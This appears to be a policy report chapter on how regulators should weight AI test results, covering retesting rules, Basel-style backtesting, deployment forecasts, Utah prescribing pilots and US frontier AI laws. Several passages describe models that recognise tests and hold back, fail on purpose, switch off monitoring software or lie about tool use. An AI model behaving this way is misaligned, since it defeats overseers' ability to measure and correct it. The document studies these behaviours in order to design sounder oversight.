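The pass mark also needs a margin for chance errors. In deVadoss's 400-trial test, a system passes with at most 11 failures, or 2.75%, although the limit is 5%. This gap protects the public from systems that pass by luck, but it also fails many acceptable ones. A system with a true failure rate of 3.3% has only a 33% chance of passing. Its chance rises to 91% with 1,600 trials. A developer can therefore narrow the margin by paying for more trials, but they won't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

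### Several tests that fail in different ways

In 1990 the first pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope were blurred because its main mirror was the wrong shape by about a fiftieth of the width of a human hair. The mirror had passed its tests before launch. Gasser and colleagues explain that the testing instruments were badly calibrated and that there was no effective independent check. They want AI regulators to use several measures, each covering a different aspect of a system, so that one measure can expose errors in another.

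The gain can be large. In the earlier invented example, a model that passes the better test has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. If it also passes a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, that chance falls to 1.1%. If a wrong release is 50 times as bad as a wrong block, the regulator needs the chance to be below 2.0%, so it could release the model after both tests but not after the first alone.

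If the second test misses exactly the same dangerous models as the first, the chance that M is dangerous after two passes is still about 3.6%. The second test then only adds false alarms, raising the share of safe models flagged by at least one test from 5% to almost 10%. The tests could share the same blind spot if M recognises both. Kaur points out that if a model uses a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, all the tests together can reveal only what that strategy allows. The regulator should ask what could make both passes wrong at once before counting them as two pieces of evidence.

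Regulators also have to specify in their rules how to combine the results. The OECD does this for eye damage, with guidance on when to test a chemical further and when to make a final decision. Without such a rule, a developer could run five tests and rely on the one that M passed.

### Assumptions, expiry dates and defaults

*Declared assumptions.* Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims. A regulator can make each assumption a condition of its permission. Suppose M's developer assumes that criminals will have access to M only through a monitored service. If somebody steals the model and posts it online, the assumption is false and the permission lapses. The European Commission's chapter similarly asks developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold.

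This device needs independent experts with time to review the lists, and it fails if they approve standard wording without checking it. It also can't protect against an assumption that nobody noticed they were making.

*Expiry dates.* Gasser and colleagues propose making a benchmark invalid after a set time unless somebody shows that it still works. Individual results can expire too, which deVadoss compares to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate that stays in force only while the owner maintains the aircraft properly. A stated date also simplifies court cases, because the victim can show that the company kept using the system after its permission ran out, rather than argue over whether it was careless to rely on an old test.

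Expiry dates make developers pay for more tests, and the dates chosen are often wrong. A rule that kept AISI's Zero Energy network valid for two years would have left regulators relying on a test that could no longer separate the best models. Results should therefore also expire when something important changes, such as the tools M can use or how long it can run. Unlike a pass, an alarm should stand until the developer shows what has changed, because M does not lose the ability to attack a network when a test result expires.

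Some evidence will be missing or in dispute when the regulator has to act, so the rule should state a default. If the default is to allow release, a developer can gain by not running a test or by disputing its result. Keeping the restriction in place instead requires the developer to produce the evidence.

American pesticide law has a default of this kind. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it must apply an extra tenfold safety margin when it assesses risks to infants and children. It may use a different margin only if reliable data show that children would still be safe. A company that wants a smaller margin therefore has a reason to supply the data, and children keep the protection in the meantime.

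But Congress didn't define "reliable data", and the dispute in the Ninth Circuit's *Northwest Coalition v. EPA* (2008) was about what those words meant. An AI law that lifts a restriction on developers who provide "adequate evaluations" would invite the same argument. The law should specify who judges the evidence, by what standard, and what happens if two qualified evaluators disagree. For example, the restriction could stay in place for 60 days while a third team repeats the test.

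A strict default can also last longer than anyone intended if nobody knows how to produce the evidence. Keeping it in place may be right for a catastrophic danger. For a smaller one, the regulator should offer an alternative, such as letting the developer replace the missing test with closer human supervision.

### A claim with a number and a date

deVadoss combines several of these devices in what he calls a conformance claim. The claim is about a complete system in a particular use, and it gives a limit on how often the system fails. Suppose an electricity company uses M to answer customers. Its claim could be that M gives a wrong answer to fewer than 5% of enquiries, and it would specify:

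- the exact configuration, including the version of M, its instructions, its tools and its memory;
- the mix of uses, such as 60% questions about bills, 30% about power cuts and 10% about moving house;
- the confidence, meaning that the test would approve a system at the 5% limit no more than 2.5% of the time;
- how long the claim lasts, and what replaces M when it ends, such as human staff.

The company withdraws the claim if monitoring raises an alarm, if anyone changes the configuration, or when the period ends. A regulator can check all of this more easily than a statement that M is "safe" or "reliable". Secret-sample audits could supply the test results.

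An average can still hide serious failures. Suppose 1% of enquiries come from people who depend on medical equipment at home, and M gets 15% of those wrong but only 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is 2.1%, so by deVadoss's calculation M has an 85% chance of passing the 400-trial test. To give those customers their own guarantee, the auditor needs 312 of their enquiries. That would take a random sample of about 31,200 enquiries, unless the auditor can identify these customers and sample them separately.

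The format suits everyday failures that someone can count, but not the risk that criminals will use M to black out a region, because nobody can declare in advance what mix of attacks they will try. Like the secret-sample audit, it hasn't been tried on a real AI system.

### When developers can try again

Suppose a test wrongly approves a system exactly at the limit 5% of the time. If the developer withdraws the system and brings it back for a new test, it gets another 5% chance. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false approval is

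1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 1 − 0.358 = 64%

The 64% is an upper bound. With 400 trials and a 5% limit on the failure rate, the loosest rule that keeps the chance of a false approval under 5% allows 12 failures. That rule wrongly approves such a system 3.6% of the time, so the chance of at least one wrong approval in 20 attempts is about 51%.

Drug companies found this loophole long ago. Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) describes laboratories that responded to a failed test only by testing again until the product passed. The FDA called this practice, known as "testing into compliance", unscientific. BioPharm International calls it the worst abuse of statistics in the field, but argues that a court and the FDA turned a minor quality control problem into a major one after a 1993 lawsuit against Barr Laboratories. Honest laboratories sometimes need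 to repeat a test, so a complete ban on retesting would go too far.

One solution is to divide the 5% chance of a false approval equally among the attempts. With 20 attempts, each gets 0.25%, so a system can fail no more than eight of 400 trials to pass, instead of 12. A good system that fails 2% of the time would then pass a given attempt 59% of the time, compared with 94% under the 12-failure limit.

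deVadoss simulated other ways to divide the permitted error over 24 attempts. In each attempt, the system had a 70% chance of being a good one, with a failure rate of 2%, and was otherwise exactly at the 5% limit.

| Permitted error | Good systems approved | Sequences with at least one false approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at every attempt | 94% | 23% |
| Halved at each new attempt | 21% | 1% |
| Drawn from a budget that grows with each approval | 92% | 34% |

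Halving gives the strongest protection but eventually makes the test almost impossible to pass. The growing budget did slightly worse than the simple rule on both counts here, but it limits the expected share of approvals that are false, even if most of the systems developers submit are bad. A regulator that can tolerate a few mistakes among many approvals might choose it, but one that fears a single catastrophic mistake should not.

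Repeated testing mostly causes false approvals of systems close to the limit. When deVadoss made the bad systems fail 8% of the time instead of 5%, none of the three rules produced false approvals at a detectable rate. If the test itself is sound, repeated testing is therefore unlikely to win approval for a system well over the limit.

The regulator has to count every attempt, including abandoned ones. It also has to count attempts by company, or a developer could split one product into ten and get ten separate budgets. After a failure, it can require the developer to find the cause and fix it before testing again.

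### How much testing to require

Each of these devices creates work, and EU law requires regulators to show that the burden is proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, by Mougan and others in *Science*, works out what this could mean for AI tests. Several contributors work at the European AI Office, which oversees the rules for the most capable models, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

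A required test has to meet three conditions. It must be *suitable*, meaning that it gives the regulator useful information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, relate closely to the feared harm and follow sound measurement practice. It must be *necessary*, meaning that no other test gives as much information for less burden. And it must be *balanced*, meaning that the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. Burden includes money, staff time and access to sensitive parts of the model, and the regulator should judge it relative to the developer's size.

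The paper suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. It compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and costs more to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, is highly realistic, and appears to be the most expensive.

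If a model clearly fails HonestCyberEval even with the flaw pointed out, it is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because real attackers have to find the flaw themselves. Failure on this test can therefore be stronger evidence of safety than success is of danger. The opposite is usually true of hacking tests, and the difference comes from how hard the test is. Failure is informative when the test is easier than the real attack, and success is informative when the test is as hard as the real attack. Even on an easy test, failure is weak evidence if the model failed on purpose, and the test can't clear frontier models that routinely solve such tasks.

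Changing the type of test can provide more information than adding prompts. Kaur compares a set of prompts with an expert campaign that, using illustrative rates, would break 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails to break M, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on a benchmark meant to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. Regulators can reduce the burden by asking for tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones instead of more prompts.

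Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to weigh information against burden. The expected-cost rule offers a rough one. In the earlier example, where a wrong release was 20 times as bad as a wrong block, the better test reduced the loss from errors across 1,000 models from 900*B* to 645*B*, where *B* is the loss from blocking a safe model. That is a reduction of about 0.26*B* per model, so if *B* is a year's benefit from M, the test is worth a delay of up to about three months. The weaker test, with a sensitivity of 30%, would not justify any delay because it could not change the release decision.

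Precaution is also a binding principle in EU law, and the paper gives considerable weight to testing until the regulator is confident enough in its estimate of the risk. For some dangers no affordable test will provide that confidence, and the regulator then has to rely on its default.

### Two results for the same model

Suppose M completes the attack on the simulated electricity company in two of ten attempts, with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network. The developer wants to release M to the public. In a separate test, M has 600 chances to switch off the software that monitors it while it does engineering work, and it never does. The developer cites this result when it asks the regulator to drop a rule that a person must approve every change M makes to a power company's controls.

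For the hacking alarm, the regulator has to decide whether criminals could use the version on sale to cause a blackout. The test supports only the narrower claim that M can complete this attack when there are no safeguards or defenders. The testers read the records and confirm that M worked out the attack instead of remembering a published solution. An alarm from a hacking test has a medium grade, so the regulator may use it to set conditions on release.

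The possible losses determine which conditions the regulator should set. The earlier example with three options put the loss from a wrong release at 50*B*. With those invented figures, limiting M to vetted users has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between about 0.7% and 12%. Suppose the regulator now thinks there is a 60% chance that M can attack a real electricity company and, if it can, a 10% chance that criminals could get past the safeguards. The probability of danger is then 6%, so the regulator should limit M to vetted users. If the developer instead planned to publish M for download, criminals could remove the safeguards, so the probability would be close to 60% and the regulator should temporarily block the release.

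The rule could read: "Only vetted users may access M until 31 March. To end the restriction, the developer must show that the safeguards withstand attack by an independent team. If that evidence is missing or disputed, the restriction continues for three months. A later failure by M on the same network does not end the restriction."

M passed its misalignment test with 600 clean runs, which put its failure rate on that test below 0.5% if M behaved normally. The developer claims that M will not evade oversight, but the test covered only one way of doing so. If the regulator keeps human approval, the company loses time even if M is trustworthy, but dropping it could let a misaligned M damage the power supply and hide what it did.

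M's internal activity suggests that it recognised the test in 80% of the runs. If M holds back whenever it recognises a test, the upper limit on how often it attempts to evade oversight rises to 2.5% of changes, or up to 25 attempts a day at 1,000 changes a day. The developer hasn't tried the test on a model known to evade oversight, so nobody knows how many such models the test misses. The test has a low grade, so a pass may only inform the regulator's decision.

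The rule therefore still requires human approval. It could add, "The developer may apply again when the test has detected models with known hidden faults, and when M has behaved well in a secret sample of its real work." The engineers' reviews would already provide some evidence about M's work, but M might behave well because it can detect that they read every change. A fairer trial would let M make minor changes without approval and have engineers check a secret sample afterwards.

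The weights would differ if the results were reversed. If M had failed all ten attempts at the attack, it would have passed the test, but that pass would have a low grade and would not justify lifting an existing rule that limits access to vetted users. If M had switched off its monitor once in 600 runs, the regulator should have demanded the full record and paused any plan to give M more freedom. Once another team had reproduced the behaviour, the regulator could have suspended M's access to power controls.

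## Compare test results with what happens after release

After giving weight to a test, regulators should compare its predictions with what later happens, which is called backtesting. They can then give the test more weight if its predictions were right, and should give it less if they were wrong. Bank regulators have worked this way for decades, and their rule is precise enough to show what a similar rule for AI would need.

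### How bank regulators score banks' own forecasts

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital to absorb losses. Some may use their own risk models to work out how much, which gives them a reason to build models that underestimate risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* sets out how supervisors guard against this. The committee is a group of bank regulators hosted by the Bank for International Settlements.

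Each day, the bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The supervisor counts the days with bigger losses, called exceptions, over 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate model should have two or three exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
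| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

The supervisor applies the multiplier to the model's measure of risk. If we leave out the other parts of the formula, a bank whose modelled risk is $100 million needs $150 million of capital after four exceptions, $183 million after seven and $200 million after ten. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

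The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision uses three zones because no single cut-off works well. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates. A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceptions would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models whose true exception rate is 3%, three times what it should be. With a cut-off of ten, the supervisor would almost never reject an accurate model, but would accept 77.9% of those bad ones. In the amber zone, the bank's capital requirement therefore rises as the evidence against its model grows, and the bank can present more information before the supervisor takes further action.

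Some details make the rule harder to evade. A day with missing figures counts as an exception, so a bank can't avoid exceptions by losing its records. The bank must explain every exception in writing, and it needs a year of backtesting results before the supervisor approves the model.

The rule counts the days when losses exceed the forecast but doesn't measure by how much, so a model could stay in the green zone for years and still badly underestimate losses in a financial crisis.

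### What AI lacks for a similar rule

A bank gets a new outcome every trading day, whereas the disasters that frontier AI tests are meant to predict are rare or have never happened. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that model M is dangerous, and that a dangerous M would have a 10% chance of causing a blackout in any given year. After a year without a blackout, the chance that M is dangerous is still 9.1%. After ten such years, when M will be long obsolete, it is 3.7%.

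Bank supervisors also know what to count, because they can identify an exception from two numbers in the bank's records. Most AI tests do not produce a forecast that regulators could check against what happens after release. If M completes a simulated attack in two of ten attempts, regulators cannot tell from that how many criminals will succeed with it in a year.

A third difficulty is that AI systems change quickly. Developers replace models within months and change the models' instructions and safeguards in between, so a year of outcome data may describe a product that no longer exists.

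Acting on an alarm changes the outcome too. If the regulator limits M to vetted users and no blackout follows, either the alarm was false or the restriction worked. Bank supervisors face a milder version of this problem, because traders can change the day's loss by buying and selling after the model has made its forecast. The Basel rule therefore counts exceptions twice, once using the actual loss and once using the loss the bank would have made if it had kept the previous evening's holdings, and uses the higher count. The nearest equivalent for M would be a record of the attacks that its safeguards blocked, with an expert judgement on whether each would have worked.

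For everyday failures, however, a regulator could use the Basel zones almost unchanged. Suppose an electricity company claims that M answers no more than 1% of customers' questions wrongly, and an auditor checks a secret sample of 250 answers. If up to four are wrong, M is in the green zone and the claim stands. If five to nine are wrong, the company has to supervise M more closely and pay for a larger sample. If ten or more are wrong, M loses its permission. A system that is wrong 3% of the time would still reach the green zone 12.8% of the time, but the chance of it doing so in all of four independent samples is only about 0.03%.

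### OpenAI's forecasts of its own models

The most thorough published comparison of a model's predicted behaviour with its behaviour after release comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write one instead. To forecast the new model's behaviour, they had an AI grader count how often these answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or helping with violent crime. After release, the same grader counted the same misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

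The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised their forecasts after the model came out, but finalized them before looking at the outcomes. They later found two errors in their data, and correcting each one made their method look worse.

They compared the simulation with a more traditional test, which used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Thirteen of the rates that both tried to predict changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and the traditional test for seven, which is about what chance would produce. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the traditional test for extremist content, but in real use the rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. However, the traditional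 test's designers chose hard prompts to put models under stress, and such prompts are poorly suited to forecasting how often failures will happen.

Forecasts of the actual rates were rougher, and usually within a factor of two to five of the truth. The results for GPT-5.4 include some striking successes and failures:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
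|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, and they have since fixed what they think was the main fault.

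On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would behave like its predecessor. They were better for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so a regulator could not have used the forecasts only for those cases. This comparison is worth demanding of any test, because a regulator could rely on the previous model's record instead if the test predicts no better.

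The study also doesn't show whether the grader recognises harm. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so if it overlooks some kind of harm, both will be too low but still match. A regulator would want independent people to grade a sample of the real conversations.

Outsiders can do a rougher version of the same check. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of OpenAI's recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts from the public data were still right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more. A regulator could use this check to see whether a developer's forecast is plausible.

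Like a secret sample of real use, the simulation will usually miss rare disasters. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks from a small test. A thousand requests may produce no dangerous answer even though one of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. The method measures these small probabilities directly and uses them to forecast the highest probability of a dangerous answer among the far larger number of requests that users send. It needs test requests that resemble those in real use, so it cannot anticipate a new kind of attack.

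### Monitoring after release

Backtesting needs someone to record what models do once people are using them. In 2025 NIST held three workshops on this kind of monitoring, with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort what they found into six categories. The examples on the right are invented, for an electricity company that uses M to answer customers:

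| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How many answers about bills are wrong |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | How often M is slow or unavailable |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Whether staff notice M's mistakes |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to obtain other customers' data |
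| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether M's records meet privacy law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Whether some groups of customers get worse service |

Rao and colleagues report gaps that are a serious problem for backtesting. Practitioners have no trusted standards for what to monitor or how. Each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, and one workshop participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". Developers often don't know how their customers use a model unless the customers monitor it and share the information, which privacy law or contracts may prevent. Employees sometimes use AI at work through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Competition discourages companies from spending time on oversight, and human reviewers can't keep up with systems that spread quickly.

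An incident database also rarely records how often people used a system without trouble. If reports about M double in a year, M may have got worse, it may have twice as many users, or journalists may have become more interested in it. To compare a forecast failure rate with the real one, a regulator needs to know both the number of failures and the number of uses. Laws that require companies to report incidents help regulators count failures, but not necessarily uses.

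NIST (2026) collects opinions and does not measure how common each problem is. It lists basic questions that remain open, including how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing. A regulator can start backtesting before all of these are answered. It can choose one kind of failure, define it, and require the developer to report the number of failures and the number of uses every month.

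### What happened after outside evaluators raised alarms

Researchers can also look back at whether anyone acted on test results. Stephen Casper and three co-authors did this for outside evaluators in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

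Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that could point to a real hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety policies. The researchers judged that 179 of them met their criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of those (86%) they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a definite measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and said publicly that it was responding to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

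The public record cannot show how many of the 154 findings companies really ignored. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. If companies had adequately addressed half of the 154 findings without saying so, the share with an adequate response would rise from 14% to 57%. A public response also does not prove that the fix worked.

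The study also leaves out the tests that developers run themselves, which are more common. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, and found that 68% were internal. Companies may respond more readily to their own results. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's release in response to its own tests.

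Adverse findings by outside evaluators have had few visible consequences, and almost none that were binding. This complicates the claim that regulators and companies trust tests too much, because if they gave alarms too much weight, the record should contain many restrictions that later proved unnecessary. The record suggests that these alarms get too little weight, or at least that nobody can verify that they get enough. But the Belfer Center study looked only at adverse findings, so it doesn't show how much people trust a pass. Companies could be relying on weak passes to release models while also neglecting well-founded alarms.

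It does not show that the alarms were right, either. Someone could check this by reviewing the 154 findings to see whether the predicted harm occurred. The cases where a company really did nothing are unusually useful for backtesting because, if no harm occurred, a new safeguard can't be the reason.

### Utah's staged loosening of oversight

A regulator can also build the comparison into the terms of its permission, loosening oversight as a record of real use builds up. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health's AI system, which prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, which covers 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. In the third, a doctor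 reviews a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

Mistakes should be fairly mild, because the system treats only adults without severe acne, prescribes only treatments applied to the skin, and must choose from a list approved in advance. Before the launch, Nolla reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. The first stage is a chance to check that figure. If it is right, doctors should object to about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of ten or more objections is less than 1%. That many objections would therefore be a good reason to extend the first stage.

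By the formula for clean records, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would mean the serious error rate is probably below 3%, and 500 would lower the limit to 0.6%. These limits are low enough for acne cream but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 200.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the stages depend on how many patients the system has treated. Utah could strengthen the design with a Basel-style rule that also sets an error limit, above which the next stage can't start. Doctors who see the AI's choice first may approve it out of habit, so Utah could also ask them to write their own prescription for some patients before they see the system's, and later ask the patients whether the treatment worked.

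An earlier Utah pilot shows why it helps to settle such numbers in advance. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. A doctor had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the plan was then to sample about 10% at random, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, reports that in April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and the officials in charge of the pilot replied the next day (Utah DOPL and OAIP, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). By then, comparisons with supervising clinicians' decisions had found incidents rated between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate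 risk", according to Hooper Lundy. If the state and the board had agreed beforehand on how many incidents of each kind would end the pilot, they could have argued about the count instead of about whether to trust the system.

Staged loosening works for acne because there are many patients, a doctor can judge each decision, and the state can stop the pilot before it does much harm. For the same reasons, it would work for M's answers to electricity customers, but not for finding out whether criminals can use M to cause a blackout, because the first failure could be a blackout.

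### When to change a test's weight

A regulator should decide in advance what evidence would change a test's weight, just as it decides in advance what a result may do. These rules are a suggestion:

| What the regulator learns after release | What happens to the test's weight |
|---|---|
| Forecasts fixed in advance come true over several releases, and beat the assumption that nothing changes | It rises, for that claim only |
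| Failures exceed the forecast by somewhat more than chance would explain | Passes count for less until a larger sample settles the matter |
| The developer's records are missing | The missing cases count as failures |
| A model that passed causes the harm the test was meant to predict | Passes lose their weight until the testers find out why |
| Alarms turn out to come from faulty scoring | Alarms from that scorer need a human check |
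| A fault affects every result, such as leaked tasks | The regulator withdraws the test and reviews the decisions that relied on it |
| Nothing happens for a year | It stays the same, unless the test predicted frequent failures |

Regulators should give more weight to a dangerous model that a test misses than to one it catches. Suppose a regulator thinks a test is equally likely to miss 10% or 50% of dangerous models. If the test passes a model that proves dangerous, the probability that the test has the higher miss rate rises from 50% to 83%. If it catches a dangerous model instead, that probability falls only to 36%. After one miss, the test must catch three dangerous models before the regulator should think the lower miss rate is more likely.

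When a test misses a problem that appears after release, the regulator can give less weight to a pass on that test without giving less weight to an alarm, because a miss is little evidence of whether the test's alarms are reliable. The regulator should also restore weight more slowly than it removes it. Under one of the Basel rules, a trading desk that has lost the right to use its own model must have an acceptable backtesting record for the past 12 months before it can use the model again.

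## How current and proposed laws weight test results

The Basel rules adjust the weight given to banks' models based on their track record, but no frontier AI law in force does the same for tests. Most existing rules require developers to test their models, or to explain how they test them, and let the developers decide what the results mean. Three proposals before the US Congress would give the government more say.

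Suppose model M completes the attack on the simulated electricity company in two of ten attempts, and its developer wants to release it anyway. California could not stop the release. The EU could restrict M, but the developer could release it without waiting for EU approval. One of the proposals in Congress would require the developer to get approval before releasing M.

### State laws that rely on disclosure

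California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

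SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, but does not name any test or set a pass mark. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If M's developer has promised not to release a model that can complete such an attack, that promise is binding, but if it has promised only to consider the result, it can release M. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. They can also change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

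A developer that skips a test it promised to run, or fails to publish its report, risks a fine, but the state cannot keep the model off the market.

The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes a stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required outside audits of developers' safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules backed by more evidence.

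*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an evidence dilemma for lawmakers. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in policies that do not work, but delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had already recommended the law's "evidence-generating transparency measures" as a blueprint.

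The dilemma is a good reason not to write a particular benchmark into a statute, but a weaker reason to delay measures that a government can easily reverse, such as a one-month pause while somebody repeats an alarming test. SB 53 produces evidence mainly about the dangers that companies choose to test for. If no developer tests whether its model would evade oversight, California will not learn the answer from the published reports, even if it has all of them.

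SB 53 also relies more on trust than on verification. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first outlined this "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI, warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and used the example of the tobacco industry to show why outsiders need to check companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. California can compare a company's account with incident reports and whistleblowers' complaints, but SB 53 does not give it the power to test M. Singer and colleagues agree that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and call the law a first step.

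New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators dropped that prohibition in the final deal. California had also considered restricting releases before it settled on disclosure requirements.

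Illinois's SB 315 stands out because it requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported them accurately. That would catch a dishonest report, but if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework, a useless test can still pass the audit.

These laws give passing results a reasonable amount of weight, given how immature the tests are, because no company needs a pass and no pass obliges the state to do anything. But they give too little weight to results that show a dangerous capability. If a model takes over a network in a hacking test, that is good enough evidence to justify temporary limits on who can use the model, yet none of the three states can impose such limits based on a test result.

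### The federal order on hacking tests

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, uses test results to choose which models the government should examine. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires several agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models qualify after consulting other officials.

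If M scores above the threshold, its developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, including submitting M for testing, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

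*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release, because it sets up classified benchmarks and a government-run review period. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* instead describes the order as part of a line of voluntary federal testing, and notes a continuing shift away from questions such as whether AI shares human values and towards security.

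Using the test as an alarm fits the science well. Hacking tests are among the better tests of frontier models, and a false alarm delays a willing developer by at most a month. But the order provides for no further examination if M scores below the threshold, even though M might have scored higher with more time or different tools. A score just below the threshold should lead to a second test. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify for examination.

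An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and is plenty for a hacking test that a model finishes in hours. It is too short for a trial like the eight-week laboratory study of AI help in biology, which would have fit into 90 days.

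Keeping the benchmark secret protects it from contamination and misuse, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold makes sense or how often the benchmark misses a dangerous model. The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The government has not disclosed it, so outsiders cannot judge the terms of access either.

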